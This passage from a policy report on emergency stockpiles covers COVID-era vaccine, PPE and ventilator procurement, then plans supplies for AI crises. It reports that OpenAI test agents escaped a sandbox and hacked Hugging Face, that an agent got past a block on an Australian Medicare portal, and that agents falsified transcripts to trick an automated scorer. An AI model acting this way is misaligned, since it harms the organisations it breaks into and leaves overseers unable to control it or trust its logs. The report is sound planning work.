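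A planner therefore cannot assume that the act will be in force when an emergency begins. If a pandemic had started in October 2025, HHS would have had only its ordinary contracts and any delivery dates it had already negotiated. Those agreements remain binding during a lapse, which is a good reason to sign them in advance even while the act is in force.

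## Reserving factory capacity and buying in a hurry

A government that has not stored enough of a product can pay a factory to keep capacity free, or buy whatever the market offers once the crisis begins. The United States reserved capacity for COVID-19 vaccines at a plant in Baltimore, but only about a quarter of the doses made there were usable. The United Kingdom bought protective equipment on the open market and eventually got enough, but wrote off nearly two-thirds of what it spent.

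### The vaccine plant in Baltimore

On 24 May 2020 HHS signed a $628 million contract with Emergent BioSolutions, a longtime government supplier, to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at its Bayview plant. Neither vaccine was ready for use. Emergent had to keep the reserved capacity, including its staff, ready to manufacture to federal quality standards. In July HHS added $30 million to reserve more capacity. Johnson & Johnson signed its own production contract with Emergent for $482 million, and AstraZeneca signed one for $174 million.

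These figures come from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The staff had a political interest in blaming the Trump administration, but most of their evidence is inspection findings, internal emails, and briefings from the FDA and the two vaccine companies.

Government inspectors had found the plant's faults before HHS signed. In April 2020 BARDA reported a "failure of quality systems". FDA found that employees had no training in their particular tasks and that the plant did not separate its work areas well enough to prevent contamination. Robert Kadlec, whose division of HHS included BARDA, later said nobody had told him about these findings. On 11 June FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the company ready for commercial operations, but Emergent began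 making AstraZeneca's vaccine commercially in late July.

Bacteria or other microbes spoiled seven AstraZeneca batches in October and November. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found that a batch of its vaccine was contaminated with AstraZeneca's. HHS stopped production in April, FDA allowed production of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to restart in July, and Emergent resumed work in August. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal* (2022), every dose Emergent made after that was unusable.

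| What happened to the doses | Millions |
|---|---|
| FDA released them | 180 |
| Made before the April 2021 halt, destroyed for poor quality | 240 |
| Made before the halt, expired in quarantine | 60 |
| Made after the restart, rejected or abandoned | 225 |
| Total | 705 |

Some of these batches were never finished, so the table counts vaccine material by the number of doses it would have filled. The public learned the scale of the loss slowly. In May 2021 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021) still referred to up to 15 million lost Johnson & Johnson doses. Before the 2022 report, the company and federal officials had disclosed 85 million lost doses across both vaccines, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*.

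HHS had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it ended the contract in November 2021. That is about $1.83 for each usable dose, on top of what the vaccine companies paid. HHS could have ended the contract for default, but it settled to avoid a long court case. It did not ask for its money back, but it no longer had to pay the remaining $320 million.

### Why the plant failed

Bayview had the equipment it needed, and an AstraZeneca representative told congressional staff that the facility "was built for this" and could have done the work with proper controls. But it lacked experience of commercial production. A company can't keep a trained workforce idle for years as it can equipment, so Emergent had to hire quickly. It told HHS in summer 2020 that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. AstraZeneca sent its own teams to help in November and found that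 poor cleaning had contributed to the contamination.

Making two vaccines in one building raised the risk of contamination, because both use a modified virus grown in living cells and a trace of one can spoil a batch of the other. Johnson & Johnson concluded that staff had not carried out decontamination or waste disposal properly. Between August 2020 and April 2021, Emergent twice replaced the plant's senior director of quality, who was meant to catch such mistakes.

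Inexperience cannot fully explain the failures, because the plant did no better with practice. Emergent made 15 batches after the restart, and none was usable. In early 2022, European, Canadian and South African regulators all found that the plant still did not meet their standards. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote in June 2020 that he had been warning other executives about the quality systems "for a few years".

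Emergent's staff also hid problems. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags marking a possible quality problem from two containers of vaccine, then put the tags back that evening. An outside consultant wrote that the purpose was to avoid drawing attention. Emergent said it had been "forthcoming with the FDA", according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

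HHS had a written promise of readiness and inspection reports that contradicted it. Peter Marks, the head of FDA's vaccine division, admitted that his agency had wrongly assumed an experienced company would cope. The obvious remedy is for the buyer to require trial batches before it pays for the full reservation. Johnson & Johnson's contract priced a batch at $2.5 million in the first year, so the $30 million that HHS added in July 2020 would have bought 12 trial batches. A plant that makes a few batches every year also keeps a trained crew. A buyer of standby computing capacity could ask for a similar trial.

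### How the UK bought protective equipment

The UK's contracts for refilling its stockpile failed when the whole world wanted the same goods, according to Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on procurement. Ministers then appealed to the public for offers, against officials' advice. About 25,000 offers arrived from 15,000 suppliers in 15 weeks.

Each offer went through eight teams of officials, one after another. On one day in May 2020, more than 6,000 offers were under assessment, 371 were in active negotiation, and three were about to become contracts. Even good offers took weeks to process, although officials generally considered an offer out of date after two weeks. Separate buying teams sometimes bid against each other for the same goods, which raised the price.

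The four governments of the UK spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment between January 2020 and June 2022. The UK government wrote off £9.9 billion of unused equipment. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition (2026), a group of campaign organisations, calls the affair "one of the most expensive governance failures in modern British history".

Fraud and faulty goods probably account for only a small part of the loss. The health department put its losses to fraud at £256 million, less than 3% of the write-off, and had recovered about £63 million by December 2024. By April 2022 inspectors had checked nearly all the stock and judged 7.5% of it unfit to send to health and care workers. The 7.5% is a share of the stock rather than of the money, but most of the waste must still have been working equipment that nobody needed.

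Some contracts went badly wrong. The High Court ordered one supplier, PPE Medpro, to repay £148 million for breaching a contract for surgical gowns, LBC reported. People linked to the company deny wrongdoing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is withholding its chapter on the company because of a criminal investigation, according to its *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026).

The surplus arose partly because nobody had a central record of the equipment in English hospitals, so buyers at first assumed that the hospitals had none. Scotland, with about a tenth of England's population, wrote off about £8.35 million of healthcare equipment between 2020 and 2023. Hallett warns that the four nations bought and counted equipment differently, but a difference this large still suggests that waste on the English scale was avoidable.

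### The priority lane

From March to May 2020, officials ran a separate track, the High Priority Lane, for offers referred by ministers, members of parliament and senior officials. Suppliers in this lane had their own caseworkers and usually heard back faster.

Hallett finds that 54 of the 430 suppliers in the lane won contracts, compared with 160 of the 15,194 outside it. Suppliers in the lane were therefore about 12 times as likely to win one. (Her text gives 13 times, apparently from rounded percentages.) The health minister, Smyth (2025), told parliament that the government's count of winners is 52. Contracts from the lane accounted for £4.2 billion, or 49%, of the health department's spending on protective equipment.

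The results don't support the claim by officials who ran the lane that its success rate reflected larger and more credible offers, not favouritism. Only 11% of the lane's contracts were directly with manufacturers, compared with 28% of the others, though the data on manufacturers has gaps. Its average prices were higher for each type of equipment, which may be partly because it bought earlier, when the market was at its worst. If the lane had picked out better suppliers, its contracts should have had fewer faults, but final checks found quality problems in 21 of its 117 contracts (18%), compared with 19 of the other 257 (7%).

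The lane's weakness was that officials judged offers by who had passed them on. Nearly two-thirds of the referrers who gave evidence had not checked the supplier. The High Court ruled the lane unlawful in 2022. Hallett found no corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions, but she did find favourable treatment and recommends that no government repeat the lane. With 25,000 offers, officials had to sort them somehow, and they could have done so by price, quantity, delivery date and whether the seller owned a factory.

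### The Ventilator Challenge

The UK had no large manufacturer of intensive care ventilators in March 2020. The Cabinet Office set out to have 30,000 made in eight weeks, by the end of April. It brought together about 60 companies and supported projects to expand production of existing ventilators and, at the same time, to design new ones from parts that other manufacturers did not need.

A doctor and her engineer husband wrote the ventilator specification in one working day. Officials paired small ventilator companies with large manufacturers from other industries. Penlon, for example, worked with Ford, Airbus, Siemens and McLaren. Its group had a production contract on 26 March, 13 days after the programme began and nearly two weeks before HHS announced its first rated ventilator contract.

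By July more than 15,000 ventilators had become available to the National Health Service (NHS), a number that would normally have taken about four and a half years to produce. The target had been about twice that many by the end of April. The supply was enough because fewer patients than expected needed ventilators. If the worst forecast had come true, the programme would have delivered too few ventilators, and delivered them too late.

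The government wrote off £143.1 million on ventilator designs and parts it did not use, equal to about a fifth of the £700 million the UK spent on ventilators. Part of this loss came from trying several designs without knowing which would work. The Treasury knew the risk and relaxed its usual controls, but doctors and the medical regulator kept the power to reject a design. They rejected one from Dyson, the vacuum cleaner company, even though senior ministers had encouraged officials to buy it.

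Buying abroad in a hurry had its own problems. One Chinese model arrived in late March and left service on 19 April, after doctors warned that it could cause serious harm. The supplier refunded 70% of the price.

The programme would have moved faster if some contracts had been agreed in advance. Smiths Medical, another established manufacturer, spent a long time negotiating who would be liable if companies that had never made a medical device built a faulty one. The government could have settled that question years earlier with some work from lawyers.

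### What happened to the new manufacturers

The UK also paid British companies to make protective equipment. Problems arose with 29% of their contracts, compared with 56% of contracts with suppliers in China. Chinese gowns were £1.18 cheaper on average, but Chinese masks cost 91 pence more than British ones. The comparison is rough because the products and purchase dates differed.

That advantage did not last. Lord Deighton, who led the purchasing effort, told the inquiry that Britain cannot compete with China on cheap, mass-produced goods. John Manners-Bell, the inquiry's supply chain expert, thought most of the companies that had switched to medical equipment had probably returned to their old business. Some Welsh manufacturers had little chance to sell to the government, because it had bought its stock elsewhere by the time their products were certified.

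The American factories that expanded N95 production with federal money are likely to face the same pressure once hospitals return to their usual suppliers. The national stockpile could keep some of these factories in business by buying a share of its replacement masks from them.

### When over-ordering makes sense

The usual defence of the UK's surplus is that officials did not know how much equipment they would need, and that a shortage could have killed people. Hallett accepts this up to a point: she considers it better to have had too much than too little. Unused stock is therefore not proof of a bad decision. An extra mask is worth ordering if

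chance that someone will need it × harm if it is missing > price

Suppose masks cost £1 each and a health service may need 1 billion (a 50% chance), 2 billion (30%) or 5 billion (20%). Suppose also that each missing mask does £10 of harm, which would be right if every 200,000 missing masks led to one death and the government valued preventing a death at £2 million.

| Masks ordered | Purchase cost | Expected harm from shortage | Total |
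|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | £1 billion | £11 billion | £12 billion |
| 2 billion | £2 billion | £6 billion | £8 billion |
| 5 billion | £5 billion | none | £5 billion |

The best order is 5 billion masks, although the service will need only 2.1 billion on average. A planner who places that order should expect to waste 58% of the masks, close to the UK's two-thirds, and has an even chance of wasting 80%.

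The defence depends on the price. The last 3 billion masks have a 20% chance of being useful, so they are worth at most £2 each. The Treasury told the health department not to pay more than 25% above the recent average, but that limit rises with the market, so buyers can't use it to decide when to stop.

The argument also assumes that officials have counted what they own. If the service needs at most 5 billion masks and hospitals already hold 1 billion, buying another 5 billion wastes £1 billion without making a shortage any less likely. The UK did buy without counting, so the argument covers only part of its £9.9 billion, and nobody can say how much. It is strongest for orders placed in March 2020, when the Treasury heard that only two weeks of stock remained, and weaker for those placed after the worst shortages had passed in June.

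Delaying part of the order can be better still if a factory can deliver in time. The service could buy 2 billion masks now and order the other 3 billion only if the worst case arrives. This would cut the expected cost of those 3 billion from £3 billion to £0.6 billion, so a contract that guaranteed their delivery would be worth up to £2.4 billion.

That value disappears quickly if the factory is unreliable. If the service pays only for masks it receives and the factory delivers less than about 56% of the order, buying all 3 billion at the start would be cheaper, even if reserving the factory were free. At Bayview, the usable share was 26%.

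## Working out what an AI crisis would use up

Mask planners began by estimating how many respirators health workers would use in an outbreak. Planners for AI crises must first work out which supplies to count. Wasil and colleagues work through their scenarios in five steps: they name a threat, describe how it might unfold, list ways of detecting it, list ways of responding, and discuss the gaps. Anyone buying or reserving supplies must then estimate quantities and hours.

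### From a scenario to a list of supplies

1. Choose a few scenarios that would need different things. The Institute for Law & AI warns that nobody knows how AI crises will unfold, so a varied set is more useful than the most likely one.
2. Write down what responders would do and the hour at which each action has to begin.
3. Name what each action uses and who has it. This includes information, access and permission as well as people and computers. The Institute's eight categories of expertise, which include data forensics and the behaviour of groups of AI agents, can serve as a checklist for people.
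4. Find out when each supply would arrive and compare that with the hour of need:

hours short = hour when the supply arrives − hour when responders need it

Any supply with a result above zero is missing when responders need it, and of the missing supplies, the one needed earliest runs out first. If responders need a biologist at hour 12 and one can start at hour 60, they are 48 hours short. If they also need an official's telephone number at hour 2 and do not have it, the number runs out first, although it would have cost almost nothing to keep.

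The hours in the three cases that follow are rough assumptions. A planner should replace them with times measured in exercises.

### A cyberattack run by AI agents

Suppose AI agents break into a large company's network, and nobody knows who is running them.

| Hour | Action | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Confirm the break-in and decide what to disconnect | Security staff on call, a manager who can order a shutdown |
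| 2–6 | Copy the logs, isolate affected machines, replace stolen passwords | Storage, clean machines |
| 6–24 | Work out what the agents did | Analysts, or an AI model that will read attack material |
| 6–48 | Find out who is running the agents and get them stopped | Contacts at AI developers and cloud providers |
| 24–72 | Warn other victims | A list of contacts who will answer |
| 72 onwards | Rebuild the systems | Engineers, spare machines |

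Analysts are likely to run out first, because agents work faster than people can read. If the agents leave 20,000 logged events and an analyst needs a minute for each, reading them all takes 333 hours. Finishing between hour 6 and hour 24 would take 19 analysts working without a break. Few companies have 19 to spare, so most would give the logs to an AI model, but they may not find one that will accept the material.

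### Stolen model weights

In the Institute's scenario, hackers steal a model with strong biological design capabilities and put it online. Within the hour, the developer must first check its access logs and find out which model the hackers have. Someone must also ask websites to take the model down.

There is very little time to do that. A one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If everyone who has the file makes one new copy in that time, the number of copies doubles every 2.2 hours and passes 1,000 after 22 hours, so most of the time to act has gone before a government lawyer starts work the next morning.

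By about hour 24, the task is to limit the harm. Testers must find out what the model can do once somebody removes its safeguards, which requires computers and biologists. Some of the biologists will need security clearances, and the Institute reports that even the lower level, Secret, typically takes several months. If it takes four months, or 2,880 hours, biologists who apply at hour 0 will be cleared 2,856 hours too late.

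Wasil and colleagues consider the theft of a model's weights by a foreign state, which might keep them to itself. There would then be nothing online to remove, and outside testers could get a copy only from the developer. They recommend putting protections for the weights of powerful models in place before anyone builds those models, because a theft could seriously weaken any later government response. This is sound advice for reserve planners too, because no reserve can undo a theft.

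### A widely used model found to be compromised

Suppose a researcher reports a backdoor in a model that thousands of organisations use, some of them hospitals and power companies.

| Hour | Action | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Check whether the report is right | The model, a test for the backdoor, someone outside the developer to run it |
| 0–6 | Warn customers | A list of users, including those who reach the model through another company's product |
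| 1–12 | Take the model out of critical services | Fallback systems and staff who have practised with them |
| 12–72 | Move other users to another model | Spare capacity at rival providers |
| Days 3–30 | Repair the model and check it again | The developer's engineers, computers, an outside tester |

A power company that has no fallback is in trouble from the first hour. For everyone else, the shortage comes when they all try to change provider on the same day, much as hospitals ran short of masks in 2020 when they all needed more at once. Suppose the compromised model handles 30% of all requests, and its rivals handle the other 70% and could handle a tenth more than they do now. The rivals could then take on 7 of the 30 percentage points, leaving more than three-quarters of the displaced work without a provider.

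The first check matters more here than in the other cases because a false alarm would lead thousands of organisations to switch off a model that works. If the check misses a real backdoor, they keep using a model that an attacker controls.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The first of these cases happened within a year of the Institute's report. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws, running them as agents in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. Some of the agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and about 700 of these joined the attack.

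Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a security test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** after a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the security tests resumed on 7 July.
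- **11 to 13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th, according to Dubach, who writes about the incident on his own site.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** a third alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and told the company.
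- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- **23 to 29 July:** OpenAI shut down the family of internal models involved. It found and stopped the last saved version on the 29th.

Hugging Face therefore shut the agents out within about two days, but a week passed before anyone knew whose they were. By then each company had part of the answer, because Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server and OpenAI had the stolen credentials. On 17 July OpenAI had even written to Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. With a routine for comparing evidence, the companies might have made the connection that day.

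OpenAI's own shortage came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs of trouble, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the break-in. OpenAI had monitoring tools and people on call, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that agents were communicating or what that meant. OpenAI lacked the first item on the list for a cyberattack, somebody who understands the alert and can order a shutdown, and this was probably the cheapest of the items it lacked.

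Hugging Face needed AI analysis to reconstruct about 17,600 events, but the safeguards on commercial AI services blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face could improvise because it works with open models every day, but a hospital or a water company probably couldn't.

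The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and Dubach adds that outside forensic specialists helped the company investigate. OpenAI hired experts to investigate, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also gave access to two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

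### Eighty-four days to notify Australia

The breach of an Australian government website was smaller but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that when the portal refused the agent some information, the agent got around the block and accessed public and non-public files.

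TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the dates that followed. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September:

54 days to discover the breach + 30 days to report it = 84 days

For the first 54 days, neither the government's systems nor OpenAI detected the breach. OpenAI found it only because it was reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

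OpenAI chose to wait the other 30 days. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Investigators often want to do this, but it is a mistake in an emergency, because the victim has logs that the investigator needs and may still be vulnerable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported that OpenAI now promises to notify people even when it has only partial information.

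The email went to a public mailbox where researchers report security flaws. Services Australia took another five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. In 2026 the company seems not to have known whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues had described a scenario in 2024 in which worried employees of an AI company have the same problem, and had recommended a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies.

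Little was at stake. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records. The Australian government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that part of the task is to find out why government systems missed the breach.

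Notice can be much faster. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had informed the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours because it now monitors models in training in real time, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is one case, reported by a company with a reputation to repair. If the claim is right, though, monitoring and a decision to write sooner could have avoided most of the 84 days.

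### What a diagnosis uses

Stopping an agent takes hours, but finding out what it did and why can take months. Planners should therefore count diagnosis as a separate supply, like testing in the pandemic.

OpenAI's review of its agents' behaviour gives some idea of how much computing power an AI crisis could use. The company is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data with around 7,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. This costs more than $500,000 a day, or about $71 per GPU. The review goes back to November 2025, and The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company expected it to take months. If it takes 90 days, it will use about 630,000 GPU-days and cost at least $45 million. Diagnosing a single incident should need far less if investigators know where to look.

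| What investigators need | Who can supply it now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The developer and the victim, each with a part | Agents can falsify them, and owners may delete them |
| Access to the model | The developer, unless the weights are public | Outsiders need its consent |
| Tested forensic tools | Security companies, AI developers, some victims | Commercial AI services may refuse attack material |
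| An independent investigator | METR, Redwood Research, a few government teams | Small teams with limited access |

**Logs** must be kept for longer than a breach can stay hidden. If OpenAI had kept its records for only 30 days, it would have had no record of the Medicare breach to find on 11 August. Investigators must also be able to trust the logs. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them, usually by making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications were small, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. But such changes could still mislead an investigator who relied on the transcripts alone, so a second set of logs should be kept where agents cannot write to it.

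**Access to the model** lets investigators check an explanation by repeating the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, which requires the ability to retrain the model. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the July attack, so only OpenAI could have supplied it.

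**Forensic tools** need a trial on real attack material before an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives security teams the same warning. An organisation can simply give the logs of an old attack to the AI service it plans to use and see whether the service answers. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models. Other organisations could apply for such access before they need it.

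**An independent investigator** is the scarcest of the four. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without pay, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at 30 seconds each would have taken three people 24 working days. OpenAI gave the investigators unusually high usage limits for AI analysis, so they probably used OpenAI's own models to study the incident.

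OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what they published, although they say they noted any important removals. They did not examine the earlier incidents or how OpenAI had handled its investigation, so they could not say why staff let the tests continue after 27 June, a question that matters at least as much as what the agents did.

Even this short visit led the outside team to a different explanation of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to test questions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that many already believed their tasks were impossible. Hiding the solutions better would help if OpenAI is right, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, it would leave the agents' main motive in place.

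Governments have few experts of their own to send. The Institute for Law & AI names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Laboratories as the main American pockets of expertise. It lists MITRE and RAND among the research organisations that could help. Most other experts work for AI companies, so an investigator may come from a competitor of the company under investigation. The Australian Signals Directorate can examine Australian systems, but OpenAI holds the records of the agent's reasoning.

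Developers can and should check themselves. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. No public evidence shows that anyone outside the company has confirmed this. An AI company that investigates itself has the same conflict of interest as the lead scientist on the CDC test kit, and it has more money at stake.

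### How AI supplies differ from masks

A worker throws a mask away after use, but a GPU that searches logs this week can do other work next week. What matters for compute is how soon responders need the answer:

GPUs needed = GPU-days of work ÷ days allowed

OpenAI's review would take 630,000 GPU-days, which is 7,000 GPUs for 90 days or 45,000 GPUs for two weeks. Few organisations could find 45,000 GPUs at short notice. Unlike the masks used in a pandemic, GPUs can be reused, so the same machines can serve two emergencies a year apart.

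Compute also ages differently. A GPU may run for years and still become too slow, or have too little memory, for the models investigators want to examine. If a government buys many GPUs at once, they may all become outdated at the same time, which is one argument for renting or sharing.

Software has almost the opposite economics. The first copy of a forensic tool may cost millions, but the second costs next to nothing, and thousands of organisations can download it in an afternoon. The reserve needs one good copy and people to keep it up to date. However, a faulty tool would give everyone the same wrong answer on the same day, whereas a faulty batch of masks affects only the hospitals that receive it. Two teams should therefore build such tools independently, as with test kits.

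The largest difference from COVID-19 is that in an AI crisis the supplier may also be the source of the emergency. Mask manufacturers didn't cause the pandemic, and hospitals had no reason to doubt what they said about the virus. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the agents, held most of the evidence, provided the only access to the main model and decided what outsiders could publish. It cooperated more than it had to, but planners can't count on the next company to do the same.

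So the list of supplies should name a second supplier for each item, one that would still be available if the first were under investigation. This is possible for compute and forensic tools. Hugging Face used an open-weight model as its substitute, although some government agencies might refuse to use a Chinese one on sensitive evidence. An unreleased model has no second supplier, and a government can get access to it only by agreement or by law. Negotiations for that access should begin before a breach.

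## Holding computing capacity in reserve

A data centre takes too long to build during an AI crisis. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, calls 18 months an ambitious schedule for a large, secure one. In the first weeks, responders will therefore have to use existing machines, which other people will probably be using already. A planner has to decide in advance whose work will stop and who has the right to stop it.

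### What responders would compute

To replay an incident, investigators run the same models on copies of the attacked systems and see whether the models behave the same way. A model's output is partly random, so a single replay proves little. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 involved about 1,200 agents. If a server with eight GPUs can run 40 agents at once, one replay needs 30 servers, or 240 GPUs. A two-day replay would use 480 GPU-days, and fifty of them would use 24,000, enough to keep about 3,400 GPUs busy for a week. The figure of 40 agents per server is a guess. For a very large model it might be ten, which would quadruple the total.

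Testing a suspect model usually takes less computing but more care. Testers ask the model thousands of questions, retrain copies of it to remove the safeguards, and search for inputs that trigger a backdoor. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main team for this work. Mahmood notes that CAISI depends on costly computing for its evaluations and had received only $30 million since 2024.

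Code repair is easier to spread across data centres because each program is a separate job that can run wherever there is spare capacity. A model reads the program and proposes a fix, then ordinary processors rebuild the program and run its tests.

Defenders also need trusted models to read logs and watch their networks for as long as the crisis lasts, and a hospital under attack cannot queue for computing capacity. Hugging Face had its own machines to run such a model in July, but many organisations would have to borrow them.

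### The COVID-19 computing consortium

The United States has assembled emergency computing capacity once before, for medical research. In March 2020 Dario Gil, IBM's research director, called the White House science office to ask how his company could help, according to DatacenterDynamics. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) write in *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* that the White House office, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and IBM formed the consortium within one week. Members gave researchers free time on supercomputers and commercial clouds. PRACE, Europe's supercomputing partnership, ran its own fast-track call for COVID-19 proposals.

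By October 2021 the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second), according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). Reviewers had considered more than 180 proposals, and more than 100 projects were running or finished. Researchers studied the structure of the virus, screened possible drugs, simulated how air carries the virus through rooms, and forecast how many patients hospitals would receive. The consortium stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022, and its website lists 114 projects.

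It moved fast mainly because its members already had the machines and the staff to run them. Everyone also felt the same urgency. The organisers used NSF's existing system for receiving and reviewing proposals, and they skipped formal partnership agreements, which would have taken lawyers at dozens of institutions a long time to negotiate.

The consortium's organisers accepted only open research that scientists could publish, because nobody had settled who would own the results or how members would protect secrets, and because public and private machines were mixed. Most projects came from university groups, and companies working on treatments benefited much less. An AI crisis could involve cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure and homeland security, and the council concluded that this model would not serve any of them.

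The computing time was free to the researchers, but providing it delayed other scientists' work. Members diverted machines from their usual users, put other projects on hold and gave their own staff a good deal of extra work. The council worried about the effect on the country's long-term competitiveness but did not estimate how much time was lost.

The evidence that the consortium helped against the virus is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Its organisers count projects and publications, which don't show whether patients benefited. Two of them, Manish Parashar and Barbara Helland, helped write both the 2022 account and the council's report, which proposed a permanent version. The report does acknowledge that working earlier with the National Institutes of Health, FEMA and CDC could have made the projects more useful. The consortium is stronger evidence that institutions can pool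 computers in a week than that doing so changes the course of an emergency.

### Why its petaflops say little about AI

A computer's speed in petaflops depends on the precision of its calculations, so a figure of 600 petaflops is of limited use as a benchmark for an AI reserve unless the precision is also given. Simulations of molecules or weather generally use 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much less precise numbers, so chip makers usually advertise speeds at 16 bits or fewer.

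Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, part of which joined the consortium, has a theoretical peak of 537 petaflops at 64 bits, 2,150 at 16 bits and 4,300 at 8 bits. An AI cluster with the same ratios and an advertised speed of 600 petaflops at 8 bits would manage about 75 at 64 bits. A planner who treated the 600 as a 64-bit figure would overstate the cluster's speed by a factor of eight. The ratio differs from chip to chip, so no single conversion factor works for every machine.

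Memory can matter more than speed when running a large AI model. The largest machine with GPUs on the consortium's list had 4,608 computers with six GPUs each, which is over half of the consortium's 49,800 GPUs. Each of those computers had 96 gigabytes of GPU memory. A model whose weights fill one terabyte would need 11 of them just to hold it, and passing data between the 11 would slow it down. Many other machines on the list had no GPUs. The inventory of a reserve for AI crises should therefore list its chips and how many copies of a given model they can run, rather than petaflops, which are a better measure for simulations.

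### The plan for a permanent reserve

The council published its blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve in October 2021. It compared the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, civilian aircraft that the military can call on in a crisis. Government, universities and companies would keep using their own computers until an emergency.

A small program office would run the reserve. The office would work out scenarios beforehand and write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve, and a separate federal body would approve each activation. The office could also ask that body to activate the reserve for a crisis nobody had foreseen, which is sensible because little is known about AI crises. Members would sign agreements in advance on how much capacity they would provide, how quickly, and who would pay. Once the reserve was active, researchers would submit proposals, and the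 office would match the proposals to machines and help the researchers get started. At least one exercise a year would test these arrangements.

The council estimated three costs:

- $2 million a year for the program office
- $2 million a year for a software platform through which users could reach all the members' machines
- an extra 20% on what each participating agency spends on computing

The last item is by far the largest. An agency that spends $300 million a year on computers would spend another $60 million. The extra machines would do ordinary work in normal times. In return, the agency would have to hand over a much larger part of its whole system in an emergency, though the council did not say how much larger.

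It based the 20% on agencies' experience with similar arrangements. The figure is a reasonable starting point for a budget, but it isn't based on how much computing any emergency would use, whereas mask planners at least started from a number of infections.

The council wanted the reserve to handle sensitive work, but the blueprint's rules call for every user to plan for releasing data and code to the public. This conflict matters for AI because an investigator cannot publish working attack code or a suspect model's instructions for growing a pathogen. Responders would need separate rules, with a closed review completed within hours.

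### The exercise of August 2024

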